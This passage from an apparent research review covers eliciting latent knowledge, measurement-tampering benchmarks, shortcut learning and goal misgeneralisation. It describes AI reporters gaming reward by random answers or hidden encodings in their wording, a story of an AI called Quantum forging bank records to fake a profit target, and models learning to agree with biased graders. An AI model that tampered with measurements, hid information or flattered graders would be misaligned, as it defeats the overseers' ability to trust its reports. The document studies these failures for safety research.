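The simulator gives the same answer whenever the clips look the same, so many entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. A reporter can earn this reward without reporting the truth by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the number from which a computer generates random-looking choices. Suppose people who see a certain clip would think it 95% likely that the diamond is safe. The reporter scrambles the numbers in the predictor's state into a value between 0 and 1, then answers "stolen" if the value is above 0.95. Its answers now vary between situations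 that look identical, but the variation has no connection with the diamond.

Random answers are useless to anyone else, so other entrants proposed to reward answers that help a second AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's state. The reporter could then earn reward by hiding information in its wording. Even if the developers restrict it to yes-or-no answers and check that these are consistent, it can still encode information in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave these proposals prizes. It could break them only by assuming that such a code is easy to compute, which it considered a substantial extra assumption.

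One winner, Sam Marks, proposed to penalise sudden changes in the answers. Imagine a series of thefts in which a screen goes up in front of the camera in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on, until it goes up between two frames. At that point the translator's answers barely change, while the simulator's jump from "stolen" to "safe". But it is hard to define a small change. If the predictor stores its picture as a list of sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the list but makes it describe a very different vault, so the translator's answers are the ones that jump.

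### Why translation might come naturally

Most of these counterexamples require a predictor whose variables are very different from human ones. If a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, a reporter that reads this neuron is simpler and faster than any simulation of a person. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that even the simplest strategy works. The predictor has to represent the situation anyway, so translating that representation into words may be the most natural way to answer. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at perhaps 50%. A method that only has to work for the predictors people actually build might be easier to find.

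The developers can also train many reporters in different ways and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. This works as long as at least one reporter is honest about the plan and none has learned to raise false alarms.

Another version of the hopeful view is that honesty, once learned, is easier to keep than to replace. Developers could train a translator for a small, simple predictor and update it gradually as the predictor grows. The Alignment Research Center replied that a growing predictor might add a new way of modelling the world, such as tracking moving objects in the Game of Life as well as cells. The translator would then have to learn a whole new set of translations at once, and it could be easier to add a simulator of what a human would believe about the new part.

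Translation also may not be the more natural solution for language models. They learn from text that people wrote, so they already represent what people would say and believe. A reporter could reuse that part of the model instead of simulating a person from scratch. The argument that the facts are already in the predictor therefore supports the simulator as well.

Experiments have not settled the matter. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test methods for steering models on tasks that people cannot supervise. Some methods train on easy cases and rely on generalisation to hard ones, as the reporter does, and others use no labels. Combining the two approaches, or combining several models, sometimes helped, but no method reliably did well on all three challenges in the study.

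### Reading the predictor instead of training a reporter

The Alignment Research Center's own work has moved away from penalties on reporters. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the original report, proposes examining the reason for a prediction. In ordinary cases, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. If the forecast for a new plan depends on a different mechanism, the developers should treat the plan as suspect, even if they can't tell what the mechanism is. They don't need to translate between the two sets of variables to do this. The method could raise false alarms, because a new kind of lock would also be a new reason for the diamond to stay in view.

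The proposal depends on being able to explain why a neural network produces an output. This has become the main subject of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which now describes its research as theoretical work on formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour. A member of ARC wrote that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. ARC's reported results include fairly general methods for estimating the average output of certain random computations by analysing their structure, with accuracy competitive with running them many times. A trained predictor is much harder to analyse, because training has given it structure that a random computation lacks.

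Other researchers try to put a model's internal state directly into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this for large language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder learns to compress its input into a form from which it can recover the original, and theirs compresses it into ordinary text. The training uses no human labels, so the autoencoder has no labeller to simulate.

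The method resembles the contest entries that rewarded answers for helping a second AI reconstruct the predictor's state, so in principle it faces the same objection, that a text can carry the information needed for the reconstruction without meaning what a reader takes it to mean. With a complicated enough dictionary, one can read almost anything into a network. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they debate what it means for a physical object to carry out a computation. To check whether a particular explanation is accurate, researchers need cases where they know what happened and the visible evidence is misleading.

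## Text datasets with measurements that can be faked

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets of such cases for language models. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome, and a record of whether the outcome really occurred. They use *measurement tampering* to mean interference that makes the measurements look good when the outcome is bad.

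### Trusted and untrusted examples

Each collection has a *trusted set*, in which every measurement matches the outcome, and a larger, harder *untrusted set*, in which some measurements are wrong and neither the model nor its trainers are told which. Roger and colleagues have in mind an AI that learns first by imitating people and later by earning rewards. Developers understand its actions in the first stage well enough to rule out tampering, but in the second stage its actions may become too obscure for developers to rule it out.

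The researchers built the untrusted set, so they know its outcomes. They use these outcomes only to score classifiers and to find out how well a model can do when it trains on true labels. They deliberately left examples of tampering out of the trusted set, because labelling those examples would require a further measurement, such as a person's judgement, which tampering might also fool.

An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't.

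### From a piece of code to a diamond

One dataset turns the vault with the diamond into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a Diamond object in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run some code. The program measures whether the highest shine of anything in the vault is 5, whether the highest hardness is 5, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the vault. The outcome is whether a Diamond object is still in the list.

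| What the code does | Shine | Hardness | Printout | Diamond in the vault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robber empties the vault | No | No | No | No |
| Protector adds shiny glass, robber takes the glass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protector fakes all three measurements, robber takes the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, replaces the function that measures shine with one that always returns 5, and makes the vault print "Diamond" whatever it contains. The model's input includes the code but not the measurement results.

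A generator assembles these programs from hand-written templates. The trusted set uses 29 easy templates, which never produce a positive measurement when the diamond is gone. It has 5,000 training examples, and the diamond is still in place in half of them. The untrusted set adds 76 hard templates and has 20,000 training examples, of which 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative measurements, and 15% have a mixture.

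The other three collections have the same structure:

| Collection | Outcome | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness, printout | 25,000 | 8% |
| Generated stories | An AI made its profit target | Bank's website, call to the bank, transaction records | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of a rewritten version | 5,313 | 2% |
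| Function correctness | A program is correct | Between 5 and 10 test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% |

In one of the stories, an AI called Quantum has two months to make $5 billion. Instead of earning the money, it decides to forge the bank's website, the transaction records and the voices of invented customers. The function correctness dataset is the closest to everyday programming. For example, a function that should add two numbers might wrongly return twice the first one and still pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

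The "true" outcome is less certain in some datasets than in others. Running the code shows where the diamond is. For the stories, the language model GPT-4 predicted both what an auditor would find and whether the money was really there, so the recorded outcome is also a model's prediction.

### What each set of labels favours

Roger and colleagues took language models already trained on large amounts of text or code and trained them further on these examples (*fine-tuning*). Their first baseline fine-tunes a model on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements are positive. On every trusted example, this is the same as predicting the outcome, so a classifier for the diamond and a classifier for the measurements would fit the labels equally well.

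The second baseline also uses the untrusted set, with the measurements as labels. Like the robot's automatic scoring, this favours predicting the measurements over predicting the true outcome. In the vault collection, a classifier that always gave the true outcome would disagree with the labels on all 2,000 fake positives, which are 8% of the training examples.

Roger and colleagues test whether a classifier tracks the outcome or the measurements by calculating the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. A classifier that tracks the outcome perfectly scores 1, while one that predicts the measurements with complete certainty rates both the same, which counts as 0.5, the same as guessing. A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that a classifier tracks the outcome, because a model that predicts measurements may be less certain when the code is strange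 and so give fake positives lower ratings.

### What the models learned

Fine-tuning on the trusted set led to different kinds of solutions on different datasets. In the vault collection, both baselines did much worse than the better methods. On the stories, where a model trained on true labels was almost perfect, the baselines either failed to separate real profits from forged ones or tended to rate the forgeries higher. Rating forgeries higher matches neither the outcome nor the measurements. Perhaps an elaborate plan to deceive an auditor resembles the competent business plans that succeed in the trusted stories. On function correctness, the baselines beat every other method, but all the scores were low, partly because the models judged programs poorly even with true labels.

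One way to improve on the baselines is to remove the labels that conflict with the outcome. Roger and colleagues left out the untrusted examples where all the measurements were positive, which are a mix of real and fake positives. The remaining labels almost always match the outcome, so the two solutions again fit about equally well, but the data now include many of the harder programs. This method scored 0.90 on the vault collection. A closely related method, exclusion fine-tuning, scored 0.89 there but did not work on the other three collections.

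Probing for evidence of tampering, which reads the model's internal state, did best overall. It relies on a different set of labels. Examples with both positive and negative measurements have probably been tampered with, so they can serve as known cases of tampering, and the trusted examples can serve as known cases without it. On the vault collection, Roger and colleagues describe the gap between this method and the ceiling as large in one place and almost closed in another. No method came close to the ceiling on the other three collections.

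These labels fit "someone tampered" and "an auditor would notice the tampering" equally well. The two differ only when tampering succeeds so completely that an auditor would not notice it. Roger and colleagues made a version of the stories in which the text states whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. The method failed on this version, apparently because it learned to detect whether anyone would notice the tampering.

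Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the choice between such solutions "fundamentally underspecified" and try to learn both. Their method trains two classifiers to agree with the trusted labels but disagree confidently on some untrusted examples, without using those examples' measurements. Choosing between the classifiers then depends on an assumption about tampering, that the measurements are always positive when the diamond is there. Under that assumption, the diamond must be missing wherever the two disagree, so the classifier that answers "no" tracks the outcome. In the vault collection, this method came within 0.01 of the best one. It would pick the wrong classifier if a third party tried to make a safe diamond look stolen.

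### How far a score generalises

A score on these collections shows which solution one model reached with one training method on one dataset, and even small changes can affect it. When Daniels and colleagues retested probing for evidence of tampering, it scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite from the original study. They suspect the difference comes from the random starting point of the measurement predictor and the order of its training examples. Roger and colleagues made eight versions of the vault collection, each leaving out a different quarter of the hard templates. With weaker models, the results depended heavily on which templates were missing.

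A high score also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, which should make the programs much harder to follow, the scores barely changed. This suggests that the models were mostly picking up patterns in the templates instead of using what they knew about code. But the better methods did about as well on programs built from templates they had never seen, so the models hadn't just memorised a list of tricks.

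All four datasets are also fixed. Nobody trained an AI to evade the classifier, which Roger and colleagues list as a main limitation. An AI rewarded for fooling a classifier would look for examples where the classifier fails, much as the vault's search program searches for plans that look good.

### Learning from a labeller who makes mistakes

Labels can be wrong because of tampering, or because the labeller doesn't know the answer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues asked whether weak supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities. A small model trained on true labels stands in for the human, and a larger model learns from the small model's answers, including its mistakes. The larger model can end up more accurate than its teacher, so it doesn't copy every mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives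 an illustration in which a 60% accurate model learns from a 70% accurate teacher and reaches 75%.

As with the labellers in the vault example, a model is more likely to copy mistakes that are predictable. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that a model with a good grasp of the subject may smooth over scattered errors, but that a systematic error, such as approving whatever the user believes, is easy to learn and greatly reduces the loss. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows theoretically that, for one class of models, training on biased labels does not converge on the truth, however many labels there are.

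In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the dataset and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

A model can give the correct answer a higher probability than any single wrong answer without preferring the truth. Suppose there are ten possible errors and the model merely reproduces the frequencies in its data, where the correct answer appears 50% of the time and each error 5%. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as any one error. Krestnikov therefore calculated the correct answer's share of the total probability of the correct answer and all the possible errors. This share is 50% for a model without a preference.

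In the model with 86 million parameters (adjustable weights), the correct answer's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule. The usual comparison would have given 87.4% for random errors, which overstates the preference. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either version. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors the same and changed only how one was chosen for each problem. When the model could learn the selection rule, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43%.

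However, models sometimes favor the correct answer even when the error is consistent. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, the correct answer still had a share of 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The experiment also made the truth easier to learn than it is in many real situations, because the models saw a correct solution to every problem, whereas a labeller who falls for the same trick every time never supplies one.

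The length of training can also affect which answers a model learns. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Mallen and Belrose, describes models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In a later study with the same kind of training, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), the models often learned the correct answers before Bob's errors. On some datasets, they began to overfit before they had learned to treat the two names differently. Stopping training early might therefore favour the truth in some cases, but developers without true labels would struggle to know when to stop.

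### Telling the model who is grading

Harris and colleagues tried to use the labeller's bias by describing it to the model. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model one-digit addition problems, each with an answer proposed by a user, and asked it whether the answer was correct. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer, s, varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training.

| User's answer | Reward for an honest model | Reward for a model that always agrees |
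|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
| Wrong | 1 | s |

If s is spread evenly over its range, it averages 1, so honesty and constant agreement earn the same reward on average. Training without any description of the grader barely changed the model's rate of wrongly accepting answers, which was 47.4% before training and 47.9% afterwards.

In another version, each prompt stated how easily the grader could be swayed, so the model could learn that honesty earns more reward when s is below 1 and agreement earns more when s is above 1. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a description not seen in training, of a grader who could not be swayed at all. The rate of wrongly accepting answers fell to 21.6%, and accuracy rose to 73.8%, from 51.5% for the model trained without descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions so that they no longer matched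 the rewards removed the benefit.

The model learned to follow the description in six of the nine runs but kept agreeing with users in the other three, a split the average doesn't show. The method also requires developers to know how biased each piece of feedback is, much as the software installer's developers had to know what the evaluator believed. Harris and colleagues knew the bias exactly because they had set s themselves.

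## Classifiers and reward models that score the same and then differ

Hospital archives contain misleading clues by accident, unlike the datasets into which Roger and colleagues deliberately put misleading measurements. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new X-rays from the same two institutions, the network scored a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it 93.1% of the time. On X-rays from Indiana, the figure fell to 81.5%.

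Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, regardless of how their lungs look, scores 86.1%. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

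Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the pneumonia network as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The figures support only a weaker claim, because the network still scored 80.5% among Mount Sinai patients and 73.3% among NIH patients when each group was tested alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

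A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the model used the hospital to make its predictions. Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | Score at the same two institutions | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9% and 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
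| 9.9% and 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |

When a patient's hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on patients from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on patients from other hospitals. The Indiana figures are rough, since that archive has only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Unlike the robot's training data, the X-rays included many disagreement cases, because about two thirds of Mount Sinai's showed no pneumonia. The network used the hospital because doing so made its predictions on this data more accurate than looking only at lungs would have. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such failures structural, because the best predictor for the training data has to use the misleading feature.

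### Same data, different seed

D'Amour and colleagues focus more on data that, like the robot's, favour neither solution. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning fresh examples of the same kind as the training data. They trace underspecification to a lack of positivity.

Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, β and D. Each infected person stays infectious for D days on average and, early in the epidemic, infects β others a day. The number of infected people then grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference, just as the robot's data determined only a + b. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Yet at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the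 second. The pair that a fitting program returns depends on its starting guess for D.

A neural network starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary photographs held out from training, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

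D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", repeated this for other professions, and compared the results with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others, and accuracy on the main task barely predicted which ones did. The seed used in *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of unlabelled text, also affected the correlation.

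Developers can use disagreement between copies of a model as a test. If the copies disagree on a new kind of input, the training data did not determine how to treat it. In the grid worlds of Chen and colleagues, for instance, models trained from some seeds learned the real goal, and those trained from others learned to keep the water still. Agreement between copies is much weaker evidence that the data did determine the answer, because a strong inductive bias can lead every copy to the same wrong solution.

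### Using one feature and ignoring the other

Geirhos and colleagues use the term *shortcut* for a rule that works on held-out data like the training data but fails when the data change systematically. In their demonstration, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. During training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and its location. A network with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next learned the location, and did no better than guessing once the objects could appear anywhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned this shortcut, so the choice of architecture ruled out a rule that fit the training data.

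Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls. The experimenters later discovered that the rats were using the smell of the paint.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled test. Each picture had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph at the bottom. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. The digit is the simpler feature because separating zeros from ones takes a simpler boundary than separating cars from trucks.

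After training four standard image networks on 50,000 such pictures, Shah and colleagues shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the test pictures. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. The networks could have learned to use the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the cars and trucks to use.

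In artificial datasets, Shah and colleagues could measure a feature's simplicity exactly, by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. The simplest feature needed only one. Networks used this feature alone even when 249 more complicated ones predicted the label just as well. They did so even when the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the others were always right, so their accuracy was about 95% when it could have been 100%. Shah and colleagues also prove, for a small network with one hidden layer, that training puts nearly all the weight on the simple feature. They only conjecture that their findings extend to real data, because real features are rarely so easy to separate.

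A feature can also be easier to use because it is more prominent in the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this *availability* and distinguish it from how well a feature predicts the label. They mixed two features into a list of 100 numbers and made one feature stronger by multiplying it by a constant. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the stronger one. With enough amplification, for example 64 times, they over-relied on it even when it predicted the label only 85% of the time. In a version with pictures, a network relied more on whichever of two coloured shapes covered more pixels.

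Deeper networks had a larger bias, while purely linear models had little. The robot's reward model was also linear, yet it came to favour the sensor after only a change of units. This is probably because Hermann and colleagues' features sometimes disagreed, which gave a linear model a single best answer. The robot's features always agreed, so no single answer was best and the scale of the inputs could determine which one the model learned.

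### Learning order and the amount of data

One feature can crowd out another partly because a network learns one before the other. The usual loss for classifiers changes the model's output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. With two labels, p starts at about 0.5. Once a network has learned enough about digits to bring p to 0.99, the change is one fiftieth of what it was at the start, so training does little to make the network learn about trucks. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to *blocking* in animals, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food may fail to learn that a second cue predicts it just as well.

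Models can also learn the intended solution first, as when language models learned correct answers before the errors that went with the name "Bob".

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a formula for when a network will give up a simple feature for a better one. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a solution p, in bits, is

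L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the length of a description of the solution itself, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that the solution needs because its predictions are not the best possible. A complex solution becomes cheaper than a simple one when

N > (L(complex) − L(simple)) / (D(simple) − D(complex))

If the complex solution takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.01 bits per example, the switch comes at 100,000 examples. If the two solutions predict equally well, the complex one saves nothing, and no amount of data causes a switch. The same is true of the robot with 100 correct sensor readings, whose two goals differ only in how many bits they take to describe.

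Marty and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained to sort pictures of handwritten digits into those below and those above 5. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue. As the training set grew, the networks switched from colour to shape at about the size the formula predicted. In another version, the pictures had small watermarks, which predicted the labels better than the digits did but took many examples to learn. The networks relied on shape at intermediate training-set sizes and on the watermarks at larger ones, so more data made them less reliable on pictures where the watermarks no longer matched the labels. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

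Some of this agreement is built in, because Marty and colleagues estimate L by how quickly a network learns a feature when nothing else predicts the label. "Simple" therefore already means "easy for this kind of network to learn". The switching points are still a real prediction. It is less clear how the theory fits Shah and colleagues' results, where networks kept using a 95% accurate feature although they had enough data to learn the better ones separately. Either those datasets were still too small for a switch, or the order of learning can keep a network from switching, an effect the formula leaves out.

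### Learned rewards that fail when a policy pursues them

A shortcut in a reward model can do more damage than one in a classifier, because training then searches for behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour unlike anything in its data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated robot tasks where they knew the true reward:

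1. They trained an expert policy on the true reward and mixed random actions into its behaviour to produce runs of varying quality.
2. They labelled pairs of runs according to which had the higher true reward.
3. They trained a neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons to predict reward.
4. They trained a new policy on the learned reward, then measured how it did on the true one.

In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to move its tip to a target. The learned reward scored the better run higher in 96.6% of comparisons between new runs, but the policy trained on it rarely reached the target.

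| Policy trained on | Score under the learned reward | Score under the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |

The arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training runs, higher speed was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the learned reward extended this trend to speeds that no training run had reached. The policy training itself worked, since the spinning arm scored far higher under the learned reward than the arm that did the task properly.

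The feeding task, in which a robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth, shows that a small difference between two rewards can change what the robot does. Most training runs approached the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position rank spoon positions the same way. Behind the mouth, the distance rises again, but the signed difference keeps falling below zero. The learned reward used the signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

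Removing irrelevant inputs such as the arm's speed greatly improved the results in Reacher. It did not help with feeding, where the true reward also used the misleading feature. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict which learned rewards were safe to use. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Tien and colleagues also tested a reward model that received no information about the food, and so had no information on the outcome. The robot brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4% of runs, compared with 97% when the reward model received information about the food. The policy itself didn't need this information in this task, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it.

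All the labels in these main experiments came from the true reward, so the failures did not depend on mistaken raters. They also did not require perfect agreement between the two rewards. The random actions produced some unusual runs, and more such runs might have exposed the errors. Tien and colleagues therefore recommend using broader data and asking for new comparisons during training.

### Whether the reading or the outcome is simpler

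None of these experiments directly compares an outcome with its measurement, since a digit is not a measurement of a truck, nor is an arm's speed a measurement of whether it has reached the target. But they suggest what would make training favour one goal over the other.

If the robot receives the dust sensor's reading as an input, the signal goal is easier to learn, because the reading is a single number and the network would have to infer the state of the floor from a camera image. The results of Shah, Hermann and their colleagues suggest that a network would use the reading and might never learn to infer the floor's state.

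But many systems act without first receiving the signal. A chatbot finishes its answer before a rater scores it, so a chatbot that aimed at the score would have to predict it. To predict it well, the chatbot would need to know whether the answer is correct and which mistakes the rater is likely to miss. A chatbot that aimed at correctness would only need to know whether the answer is correct, which makes the outcome goal simpler.

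Pretraining may strengthen this argument. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned much of what a complex solution needs, so it has less left to learn. A model that already represents rooms, dust and dirt might need very little further learning to represent "the floor is clean". But as with the human simulator, the same reasoning supports the signal goal too.

A model can also contain the relevant information without using it in its predictions. D'Amour and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 copies with 30 copies of a larger image model first trained on 300 million pictures. On pixelated photographs, the larger model's average accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and its copies varied less. On photographs with altered contrast, its average accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 9.1%, but the standard deviation between copies was 1.9 points, up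 from 0.8.

Recent work finds shortcuts in much larger pretrained models. Models that answer questions about images can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reviews evidence that they do this instead of using the image, and that they classify images less accurately than their own visual components do alone. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chi and colleagues that such models answered questions about diagrams better than chance with the diagrams removed. Making models larger does not seem to be enough to fix this, judging by *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), an audit of 194 models.

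Not all of these results show that training selected a shortcut. *TopoPerception* (2025) points out that most of these benchmarks test models without further training on the task, so the models mainly exploit clues in the question. Guessing the answer to a question about a missing diagram is a sensible use of general knowledge. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image classifiers reduced their reliance on shortcuts, for example in recognising birds against misleading backgrounds. A model may therefore be easier to steer towards the intended feature if it has a concept of that feature.

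Even if the outcome goal is simpler, enough labels can outweigh that advantage. Suppose the signal goal takes 500 more bits to describe than the outcome goal, because it has to include the ways the sensor fails. Suppose also that the sensor supplies the labels, misreads one room in 2,000, and fails in ways that are predictable from the robot's input. A model that tracks the floor then needs about 0.006 extra bits per room to account for the misreadings. By Marty and colleagues' formula, the outcome goal takes fewer bits in total up to about 80,000 rooms, and the signal goal takes fewer after that.

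The 500 bits are made up, and for a real network the difference could just as well favour the signal. To estimate the difference as Marty and colleagues do, developers would have to train one network on data where only the state of the floor predicts the label and another on data where only the reading does. Both datasets would need rooms where the floor and the reading disagree.

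## Maze agents trained where the goal never moves

In a video game, researchers can keep two possible goals in the same place throughout training and then separate them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising them, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places instead, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

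They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward. It appears to pursue a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended one in most or all of training. Every reward the CoinRun agents received was correct, so the failure did not come from bad labels.

The share of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to whether its goal is to collect them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later found that a standard agent in *CoinRun* collected the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. But a crude rule that only moves or jumps to the right collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on its path. One recording was more informative, showing the agent at the right-hand wall, jumping repeatedly with the coin in plain view behind it.

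Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares helped more. The signal that corrected the agents must have been weak. If an agent that runs to the end misses about 41% of moved coins, as in Armstrong's test, then with 2% of such levels it loses at most 0.8% of the available reward.

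### Which proxy an agent learns

"Run to the end" is ambiguous, because it could mean reaching the end wall or moving right. The training algorithm, PPO, trains an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went through and continued right in all 114 runs that reached the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, and nothing in training had favored the coin over either.

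Small details can affect which proxy an agent learns to pursue. In another of their games, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents never had to choose between objects during training, but their choices in the tests were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs, one per object, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs.

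Most of these agents trained on one goal and then on another. What they learned to value in the first stage still influenced them after the second, even when it was irrelevant to the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The order of training can therefore affect which of several equally good goals an agent ends up with.

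### Levels that separate two goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how many levels like the 2% in CoinRun an agent needs. They assume the agent can see the whole level. Let V(π; θ) be the average return of policy π in level θ under the true goal.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best under the proxy goal is also best under the true goal. In a CoinRun level with the coin at the far end, for example, the quickest way to the end is also the quickest way to the coin. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best under the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal.

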